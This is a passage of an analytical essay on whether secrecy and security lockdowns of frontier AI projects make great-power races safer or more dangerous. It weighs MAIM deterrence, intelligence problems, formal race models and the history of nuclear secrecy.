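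Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear development. The difference matters for secrecy because a state that plans to retaliate only has to notice that it has been attacked, while a state that plans to act first must know how far the foreign project has got and be able to reach it. Without reliable information about the project, it may strike at the wrong time or wait too long, and if it can't damage the project, nobody has reason to fear its threat.

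A thorough lockdown keeps a rival from both seeing a project and acting against it. That gives Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang a reason beyond cost to accept security that stops terrorists but not superpowers. Theft of the weights by a great power is a step on their escalation ladder, and it narrows the capability gap that would otherwise frighten the thief. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of both disrupting a rival's development and stealing its best models.

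### Bunkers and missile shields

Much of the argument against fortified data centers rests on a comparison with missile defence. Although a missile shield is defensive, a state that has one might strike first, destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and count on the shield to stop the rest. Because of this danger, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a fortified data center would similarly let its owner pursue dominance without fear of sabotage, and favours formal understandings between states not to build such centers.

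They also doubt that fortification would work. Hypersonic missiles can currently destroy any data center above ground, so a state that wants protection would have to build underground. They estimate, without giving a source, that burying a large data center takes three to five times as long as building a standard one and raises the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be a hard engineering problem, and enlarging the bunker would be prohibitively difficult if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

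If a standard data center takes two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten on this estimate. Rivals could watch the digging from space, and the project would be alarming and easy to damage throughout. A government that starts such a bunker shows its rivals, years in advance, when they will lose their chance to act. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that rivals could sabotage the site during construction, or threaten something else the government values until it gave up.

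*Superintelligence Strategy* warns that rumours alone can make a state fear that its rival is about to gamble with everyone's security. A false rumour that a project is building a bunker may be worse than a real bunker, because it makes a rival's analyst more suspicious and makes her think she has less time, while giving the project no protection. Secrecy makes such rumours harder to disprove, since a government that hides its construction sites can't easily prove that one of them is just a warehouse.

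Not all hardening should have this effect. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation, which still allows staff vetting and better passwords. But if a rival ignores demands for transparency and hardens its project despite repeated warnings, they write, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

Hardening alone couldn't raise the analyst's confidence that a project is belligerent from 10 per cent to 90, because belligerent projects would have to be 81 times as likely to harden as peaceful ones. Peaceful projects have several reasons to harden, and MAIM gives them another, because a laboratory that expects foreign sabotage will want protection whatever its plans. The refusal to talk is probably better evidence than hardening, though a government might also refuse because it regards the demands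 as blackmail.

### What a foreign intelligence service can count

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, accepts much of the reasoning behind MAIM but doubts that states can observe one another's AI projects well enough to carry it out (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, 2025). He describes two kinds of mistake. In a false positive, American officials might notice China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is pulling ahead and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. In a false negative, they might miss a powerful new model architecture, and China would reach superintelligence unopposed.

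A government that acts on weaker suspicions will miss fewer breakthroughs but attack more cloud services by mistake. Only better information reduces both errors. If officials think a missed breakthrough means permanent subjugation, they will accept many false alarms.

Arnold's main complaint is about the proxies spies use to measure a rival's AI progress. MAIM relies on chips, computing power and data centers, but new algorithms, new architectures and ways to learn more from less data may matter as much. Companies have commercial reasons to keep these advances secret whatever their governments want, so the secrecy that protects a lead also makes chip counts a less reliable guide to progress.

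The problem is worse if a project can go from a promising result to superintelligence faster than spies can report and ministers can decide, because then nobody can wait for clear evidence. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side reasons that its rival will attack if it believes the other is close, and so considers attacking first. This can happen even if neither side wants dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. On that schedule the analyst can wait and see, but if the recursion took only weeks, she would have to act on signs of preparation, which look much like ordinary business.

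Two of the other difficulties Arnold describes affect the United States and China unequally. American frontier development is spread over at least a dozen laboratories, with more in allied countries, so China has many places to watch, but their security has been lax. Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate, because the state can watch people with few restrictions and the companies must assist it. China's openly released models partly make up for this, since anyone can test them. If American laboratories all locked down, China would lose its easier view of their work, and the United States would see no more of China's than it does now.

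Spying to measure a rival's progress is also hard to tell apart from spying to steal it, so a government that catches a foreign agent inside a laboratory will probably tighten security either way. Arnold adds that a state near superintelligence has good reason to spread false information to make itself look further behind. Rivals who know this have reason to doubt even truthful reports of modest progress.

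### DeepSeek-R1

The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 gave American officials some experience of a false negative. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes the model as a match for recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, and reports something of a panic in the United States. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call". Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American developers professed surprise, according to a Cipher Brief passage that Arnold quotes.

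The surprise at DeepSeek's R1 is good evidence for Arnold's complaint about proxies. DeepSeek built R1 with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American frontier models required, which its developers partly credited to better algorithms. Anyone who judged Chinese progress by counting chips would have thought the company was further behind than it was. The evidence that R1 surprised the intelligence agencies is weaker, because officials who "professed" surprise may not have read their briefings, and Arnold says only that R1 possibly shocked the intelligence community.

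The DeepSeek case is weaker evidence about secrecy. DeepSeek had published important techniques from its earlier V3 model and released R1 openly, so American observers mostly misjudged a company that hid little. They may have underrated it because they expected a shortage of advanced chips to hold China back. Outsiders could test R1 and argue about its actual abilities, so a lockdown at DeepSeek would have made the mistake last longer.

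The panic also led to a much milder response than MAIM would suggest, with many Americans calling on their government to make sure it won the AI race. But R1 was not a bid for superintelligence and was nowhere near the kind of project that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to sabotage. The episode shows that one side can badly misjudge the other, but it is little help in predicting how a frightened government would behave if it thought its survival was at stake.

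### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Other critics doubt that states would carry out the threat at all. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assessed MAIM for RAND soon after it was proposed, and Mazarr later restated the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China can hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory. He also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

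Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and a government can see the missiles coming in time to react. But AI capability grows in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, and a rival may not be able to judge how dangerous a system is even if its owner develops it in the open. Sabotage might also fail, since a company can rebuild a data center or move its training elsewhere.

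Wildeford and Delaney also think the victim might retaliate. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. In the analyst's terms, this raises the downside of sabotage from 20 to about 80, so none of the cases in the table justifies an attack.

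Yet the RAND authors also feared that MAIM would be dangerously unstable. In the passage Mazarr quotes, each side watches the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the outcome could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This seems to conflict with the claim that neither side would dare to attack. The two fears are easier to reconcile if they apply to different levels of escalation. Covert interference takes few resources and is easy to deny, so a nervous government might try it on weak evidence. The victim's response could then lead to a much more serious conflict that neither side would have chosen at the start.

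Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that the analyst would face her problem without MAIM, but MAIM would change the numbers in it. They want governments to become more accepting of efforts to disrupt a rival's bid for superintelligence. If that halved the loss from sabotage from 20 to 10, the threshold would fall to 10 per cent, and the permanently secret laboratory would be exactly at the threshold. But a believable threat might also stop some states from attempting a secret bid, which would lower the analyst's suspicion before she looks at any evidence. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

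They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and apparently no rival wants to test the threshold. The analogy is more useful for intentions than for observation, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas a laboratory could move from AI-assisted to fully automated research without any visible change to the building.

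The RAND objection that seems most relevant to secrecy is that halting AI development is essentially as bad for a state as suffering a MAIM attack, since it loses the program either way. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection from Rehman and his colleagues. A government that believes it has little reason to stop and strong reason to continue in secret. It also has reason to hurry if, as Mazarr thinks, a state that reached superintelligence first could prevent the attack altogether. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would help even then, since preparing for sabotage takes money and effort away from research. That may be true, but the slower project is also better hidden and harder to reach, which is what MAIM was supposed to avoid.

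### Projects too hard to damage

Some of the same critics want to make AI projects so hard to damage that nobody bothers to attack them, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Wildeford and Delaney describe an aggressive version in which the United States promises massive retaliation, hardens its AI development and makes it difficult for China to judge how advanced that development is. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without clear agreements.

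The analyst's arithmetic partly supports denial. If the lockdown that raised her suspicion to 23 per cent also halves the chance of successful sabotage, the expected benefit of an attack falls from 23 to about 11, well below the 20 needed to justify one. The laboratory is then safer, even though it looks more threatening. But if the lockdown only reduces the chance of success to nine in ten, the expected benefit is about 21, and the laboratory has frightened its rival into an attack it would not otherwise have made. Projects that are only partly secured or still under construction are the most exposed to attack.

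Mazarr offers a gentler version he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The two governments would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and back the promise with public assurances. Each would also hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure and keep spare capacity, so that a first strike could not succeed. He argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace rested on weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War and proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient.

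Both camps appeal to nuclear history, one comparing a protected data center to a missile shield and the other to a hardened silo. Which comparison is better depends on what the project can do once it is protected from attack. Rival states can both have silos without either being able to disarm the other. But if a protected AI project would soon make its owner dominant, its rivals can't tolerate it as they tolerate silos, and the shield is the closer comparison. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly through many small steps, with no single moment at which a country could impose its will. If he is right, a well-protected laboratory does not quickly become a threat, and its rivals have less reason to attack it.

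Denial also limits the kinds of attack a rival can make. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence but warns that projects may become highly resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". In the simple model, removing sabotage and cyberattack as options raises the threshold for attacking and makes an attack less likely, but it also means that any attack that does come will be an act of war.

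A project can protect itself against damage and theft without hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney's strategy hides it anyway, which gives rivals more reason to suspect the worst. Mazarr wants to conceal only parts of the infrastructure. He also wants the United States to learn as much as it can about AI progress in China, which would be much harder if Beijing took his advice about concealment.

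## Whether knowing more about a rival slows or speeds a race

Although hiding progress can frighten a rival, revealing it can also do harm, because the rival may learn that it is only slightly behind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this danger in *Racing to the Precipice*. They concluded that the more AI teams know about one another's capabilities, and about their own, the greater the risk of disaster. If they are right, a lockdown that hides a project's capabilities from foreign analysts could make the race safer.

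### A race in which caution costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that hurts every team equally.

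A team counts its own success as 1 and a disaster as 0. It counts a rival's success as 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader picks a safety level s. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. This is also its chance of success, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is the better option when s − Δ is larger than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

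With enmity at 0.5, a leader 0.5 ahead can take every precaution, but a leader only 0.1 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent risk of disaster. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, three in four pairs of teams are less than 0.5 apart. Averaged over all pairs, the risk of disaster is about 42 per cent.

If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose the same safety level s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount, and winning instead of losing is worth e times s. But half the time it would have won anyway, and it now wins with a riskier system. The gain and the loss balance when s is 1/(2e). When enmity (e) is 0.5, both teams choose full safety and the risk is zero.

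The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also cover a case in which each team knows only its own capability. For two teams they give these risks of disaster:

| Capabilities range from | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
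| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A wider range means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

Total ignorance is the safest case in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought it fairly realistic in 2013, because no team then knew how hard AI was or which route would lead there. But a lockdown doesn't produce total ignorance, because a laboratory that stops publishing still knows its own test results. A general lockdown therefore moves the race from the last column to the one before it, which reduces the risk only with the wide range and increases it or leaves it unchanged with the narrow range.

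The difference comes from which teams take risks. When teams know about each other, the danger comes from close races, but when each team knows only about itself, it comes from weak teams, which gamble because they are probably behind. A weak team wins only if its opponent is also weak, and this quickly becomes rare as the range of possible skill widens. The general conclusion that information increases risk therefore goes further than the results support. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest encouraging teams to share more when enmity is low and skill matters little, and to keep what they know secret when enmity is high or skill matters a lot.

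The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams, a range of 0 to 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 60 per cent when the teams know nothing, 72 per cent when each team knows only about itself and 67 per cent when every team knows everything.

### Attacks, fears and shared techniques

In this model, nobody can attack a rival, and a large, visible lead is the safest situation because the leader can take full precautions and the follower gives up. A real follower might sabotage the leader instead. Katzke and Futerman cite the war games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A state that published proof of a commanding lead might both slow the race and provoke an attack.

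The teams also judge the odds correctly even when they can't see each other, because they know how capabilities are distributed, whereas governments often assume the worst. Suppose a leader is really 0.4 ahead, with enmity at 0.5. If it knew the size of its lead, it could choose a safety level of 0.8. If it assumes the worst, say that its hidden rival is only 0.05 behind, it chooses 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 90 per cent, as high as if the race really were that close.

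The model also supports keeping techniques secret much more clearly than keeping progress secret. Publishing test results shows how large a laboratory's lead is, which may help or hurt, while publishing techniques makes the lead smaller. If that cuts a lead of 0.4 to 0.1, the level of safety the leader can maintain without being overtaken falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

### When luck matters

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins, but research seldom works like that. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to two states whose race depends partly on luck. A number called decisiveness sets how much a small advantage counts. A state that is 0.1 ahead in performance has a 52 per cent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and a 65 per cent chance at 6, and it is almost certain to win at 50.

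Luck gives states less reason to cut corners on safety, because doing so improves their odds only slightly. In the main worked example, where enmity is 0.9, open knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is below that. Even above that level, the disadvantage of openness may be small. With the same enmity and range of capabilities, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, which leave out luck, give a risk of about 49 per cent whether knowledge is open or private.

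Emery-Xu and colleagues explain this by two opposite effects. States that know each other's strength may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to win. As luck becomes more important, close rivals with this knowledge quickly become more careful, while a state that knows only its own weakness keeps taking risks for longer.

The paper illustrates its model with historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own program. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. These cases fit the argument for secrecy, though South Africa is an odd example of a close contest, since it was far behind both superpowers. The American missile program of the late 1950s counts against secrecy, since it grew quickly while the US Air Force wrongly believed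 that the Soviet Union was far ahead.

Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have achieved nothing. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb. If AI follows the same course, openness about progress becomes more dangerous as the race nears its end. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that states that expect rapid progress tend to see a race as decisive. If so, the case for hiding progress is strongest when takeoff is fast, which is also when securing the weights matters most.

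But what governments believe about decisiveness also matters. A government that thinks luck will settle the race may still cut corners if it expects its rival to think otherwise. Emery-Xu and colleagues say their model leaves this out, along with spying, voluntary disclosure and agreements. They also warn that hype about rapid progress could make a race more dangerous.

The claim that a wide, visible gap calms the weaker side is also open to doubt. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technology, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some evidence from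 human players, whose position in the race affected how often they chose unsafe development, while their general appetite for risk did not significantly predict it. Players in a game have much less to lose than governments, but the result is a reason not to count on a laggard giving up.

### If both sides could stop

In the cases discussed so far, someone always finishes the race. If states can also agree not to build a dangerous system, each needs to know both how capable the other is and what the other is doing.

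*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses to improve safety becomes less secure if its rival keeps going. In this model, better information about a rival can't slow the race, because racing would be the right choice even if the rival had certainly stopped. However, the formula has no term for disaster, so a state that followed it would race even if it were sure that winning would destroy it.

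Katzke and Futerman think disaster is likely enough to change the game. They call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example both sides get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they race. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 2. (Their printed table gives these last two numbers the other way round, which would make cooperation the better choice in every case and contradicts their text.)

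If p is the probability that the rival cooperates, cooperating is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Cooperating is better when p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect. With these numbers secrecy would hardly matter either, since a state would cooperate even if it thought its rival was probably cheating.

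The threshold is low because a lone cooperator gets 0, only slightly worse than the 1 it would get in an all-out race. Such a small loss is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, which assumes that superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage and that states regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If the lone cooperator gets −50 instead, cooperating is worth 60p − 50, and the threshold rises to about 86 per cent.

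Katzke and Futerman could fairly reply that an all-out race is terrible too, since it might end in war or in a system nobody controls. If both sides get −40 from racing, the threshold falls to about 56 per cent. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how much worse it is to be the only side that stopped than to be in a race that may kill everyone.

Secrecy can lead a government to race when its threshold for trusting the other side is high. A lockdown raised the analyst's estimate of a hidden breakthrough from 10 to 23 per cent. If her government takes a hidden breakthrough as proof that the other side is racing, its trust falls from 90 to 77 per cent. It still holds back if its threshold is 11 or 56 per cent, but at 86 per cent the lockdown makes it race.

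Another of their examples shows how a state's guess about its rival can determine whether it builds superintelligence. An American government thinks that building it carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it, which the government considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. If it could see enough of China's work to lower the second estimate to 5 per cent, it would hold back, even with the same values and the same opinion of the technology.

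News that a rival is close behind can make a race worse when nobody can leave it, but if both sides want the race to end, news that one has stopped can end it. This difference explains much of the disagreement with *Racing to the Precipice*. In a footnote to that paper, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with building trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

An agreement may also require sharing some techniques. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A leader that keeps all its research secret cannot make that trade. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the rewards of leading are high, this also depends on how far ahead the leader is.

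### How quickly a rival finds out

Two economic models from 2026 concern how quickly each side learns what the other is doing. The more recent one, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), describes two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this risk by keeping pace with safety research, but each is tempted to pull ahead.

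The model includes a delay between building a system and deploying it, and the rival can't see the system until it is deployed. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed and the delay is six months. A firm that cheats by secretly going at full speed gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. A longer delay would give it a larger lead. The rival can then race too, but it can't count on closing the gap.

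The delay matters only when the risk of disaster is in a middle range, where restraint is possible only if the delay is short. Below that range, firms race however well they can see each other, and above it, restraint can hold however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay. An evaluator such as METR could do so without revealing the techniques that a lead depends on.

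*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that each choose once, irreversibly, when to stop racing. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival keeps going, and the danger continues. Both firms can then rationally race until disaster is certain.

More transparency can also make things worse in that model. A firm may suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. If it can detect a stop quickly, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, and the rival can reason the same way. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore keep both firms from stopping early when they otherwise would have. Even faster detection restores the early stop, because a firm that stops can expect the other to follow almost immediately. A small improvement in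 what two governments can see of each other might therefore do more harm than good.

Both models are about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think they may also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms in these models cannot sabotage each other, and they know how dangerous the technology is, whereas governments disagree about the danger.

### Security as a reason to race

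Security can encourage racing even if it hides nothing about a project's progress, because it makes winning more valuable. None of these models includes theft, but they can show its effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states are unlikely to cut many corners to build the next fighter jet, even against a bitter rival, because losing that race is only slightly worse than winning it. Similarly, a state that expects to steal the winner's AI loses little by coming second. It would lose much more if security made the theft impossible.

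In the two-team model, a state that could recover half its loss by stealing the winner's system would have an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1. Perfect security would return its enmity to 1. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and are visible to both sides, this would raise the risk of disaster from 42 to 67 per cent. Security can also make cooperation harder in the trust dilemma. If it raises the reward for racing alone from 2 to 8, because the racer can keep what it builds, the threshold for cooperation rises from 11 to 33 per cent.

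The strength of this effect is uncertain. A government terrified of losing may race as hard as it can whether or not it expects to steal anything. But theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all the war games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. At least some people who think through an AI race treat theft as a normal way to keep up, and they would have to plan differently without it.

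Security also protects the lead, which has the opposite effect. The leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is the lead and e is enmity, and good security increases both. A leader who is 0.2 ahead, with enmity at 0.5, has a safety level of 0.4. If security doubles the lead and the enmity, the safety level stays at 0.4.

Which effect is larger depends on how much of the lead a thief could take. In the example of the laboratory that automates its research, a thief with as many chips as the victim cut a lead of forty months to about five. Preventing that theft makes the lead eight times as large, and enmity, which can't go above 1 in this model, is unlikely to rise eightfold. A thief with a fifth as many chips as the victim cut the lead only to thirty-three months. Preventing that theft makes the lead about a fifth larger, and a rise in enmity from 0.5 to just over 0.6 would leave the leader with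 no more room for caution than before.

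## What earlier weapons secrecy led rivals to believe and do

The weapons programs of the last century offer some evidence of how governments judge a rival they cannot see, a question models can't settle. Archives have since opened, so historians can compare what officials feared with what their rivals had.

### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and scientists who had fled Hitler soon feared that he would get an atomic bomb. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein raised the alarm in the United States, and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did the same in Britain.

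American fear peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, warned that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. He assumed that German physicists knew what his team knew and might have started sooner, but he had seen no intelligence about their work. His fear therefore grew as his project advanced, because any sign that an American bomb was feasible suggested that a German one was too. This fear also helped him argue for more resources.

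The Germans understood that a bomb was possible. But in 1942, just as the Americans were moving from research to production, the Germans concluded that building one would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. The historian David Holloway recounts this in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), and says he has seen an estimate that the whole German project involved about 1,000 people.

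British intelligence had a spy at a German scientific publisher and could follow Heisenberg's movements. By the end of 1943 it had concluded that the German nuclear program was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this conclusion as final while definite possibilities remained. A German bomb would have been so disastrous that intelligence gathered from a distance could not reassure him.

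Groves also commanded the Alsos mission, whose teams followed the advancing Allied armies in search of German scientists, uranium and research papers, according to the museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014). In November 1944 they captured documents at Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, later wrote that the documents proved Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the following spring, when the Allies held the German scientists and their equipment.

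The American project continued even after it was clear that there was no race with Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, at that point. The others went on to build a weapon that the United States used against Japan, which had no atomic bomb.

The Germans may also have feared an American program. Heisenberg later claimed that the German government took nuclear physics more seriously because it heard, around the outbreak of war, that the American military was funding atomic research. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* points out that the American government had not yet paid for any work on a bomb, so if Heisenberg remembered correctly, the Germans were reacting to a program that did not exist.

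Germany's secrecy was ordinary for a country at war, and it's hard to imagine the Allies believing any German announcement in 1943. The case is good evidence that a government will assume the worst about a capable enemy, but weaker evidence that greater openness would have prevented the fear.

### Flerov and the missing papers

Aschenbrenner cited Enrico Fermi's unpublished graphite measurements as a success for secrecy. But American physicists were withholding much more than graphite data, and a reader in another country could notice that publications were missing.

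Georgy Flerov was a Soviet physicist who had helped to discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. In April 1942, after an official had ignored his earlier letters, he wrote to Stalin. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Abraham Pais, 1990) reports that Flerov had found no mention of fission in recent physics journals from the United States, Britain and Germany, and had correctly inferred that scientists in those countries were working on something in secret. He asked Stalin to have someone investigate whether a uranium bomb was feasible.

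Flerov could not have learned from journals that the American and British silence hid a serious effort to build a bomb while the German silence hid only a modest research project. An analyst has the same difficulty with a laboratory that stops publishing.

It is unclear how much Flerov's letter mattered. Igor Golovin, who had worked on the Soviet bomb, said in 1989 that it "may have played some role". He had earlier said that the lack of any American response to Flerov's discovery was one of the things that convinced the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb, according to a second-hand quotation on JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history blog.

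Moscow had much better evidence than missing papers. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists reported that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. By October a British spy, John Cairncross, had passed the report to Soviet intelligence, but nobody acted on it. The German army was closing in on Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police, suspected a trap because the material from Cairncross and his fellow spies seemed too good to be real.

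On 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible. By then the British report had been in Moscow for eleven months and Flerov's letter was five months old. Holloway thinks a separate report about German work may have helped prompt the order. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist whom Stalin put in charge, read the British report that autumn and found a bomb much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. Flerov could show only that foreigners were hiding something, while the spies explained how to make a bomb. From Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviets copied.

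Even so, the Soviet program stayed small for three years. In a September 1944 letter, which the Wilson Center has published, Kurchatov pleaded with Beria for more support. In May 1945 the two men asked for another 400 people, and Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed 1,000 at most. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved, including miners and construction workers.

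Stalin knew about the American project for years and set up only a laboratory in response. He ordered the enormous Soviet crash program only after the Americans had shown everyone what the bomb could do. This sequence counts against the view that secrecy caused the crash program.

### Bohr, Franck and Stimson

Several people close to the Manhattan Project warned that keeping it secret from the Soviet Union would bring an arms race. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made this case to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August. He wanted them to tell Stalin about the project before the bomb was ready, so that the three governments could treat it as a common danger. In September, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to keep the secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

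The Franck Report, written in June 1945 by a committee of Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck, argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly by hiding the science or buying up uranium. It also argued that a surprise attack on Japan would ruin the trust any later agreement would need, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. It estimated that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. Groves was more confident, claiming in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium, but the next year the Soviets found large uranium deposits in their zone of Germany.

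On 11 September 1945, Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, warned President Truman in a letter that if the United States negotiated while openly relying on its new weapon, Soviet distrust would grow and a secret arms race would follow. He suggested telling Moscow directly that the United States would stop work on the bomb if the British and the Soviets did the same. Three weeks before the letter, Stalin had set up his own crash program to build a bomb.

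Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began his history of the Soviet bomb, but no longer did by the time he finished it. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him, for two reasons. Stalin expected another great war in twenty or thirty years, though he did not expect an American attack soon, and in the meantime he meant to deny Washington any diplomatic advantage from its monopoly.

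Holloway thinks Truman should have told Stalin about the atomic bomb. A committee of senior American officials and scientists had recommended this, but at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 Truman mentioned only a weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet officials who were there recalled Stalin saying afterwards that the Soviet project would have to speed up. Holloway thinks a frank statement might have made relations less poisonous, though Stalin could also have heard it as a threat. Between Hiroshima and June 1946, the two governments discussed little about the bomb beyond when and where to negotiate. American secrecy hid few facts about the bomb from Stalin, but he still had to guess what Washington intended to do with it.

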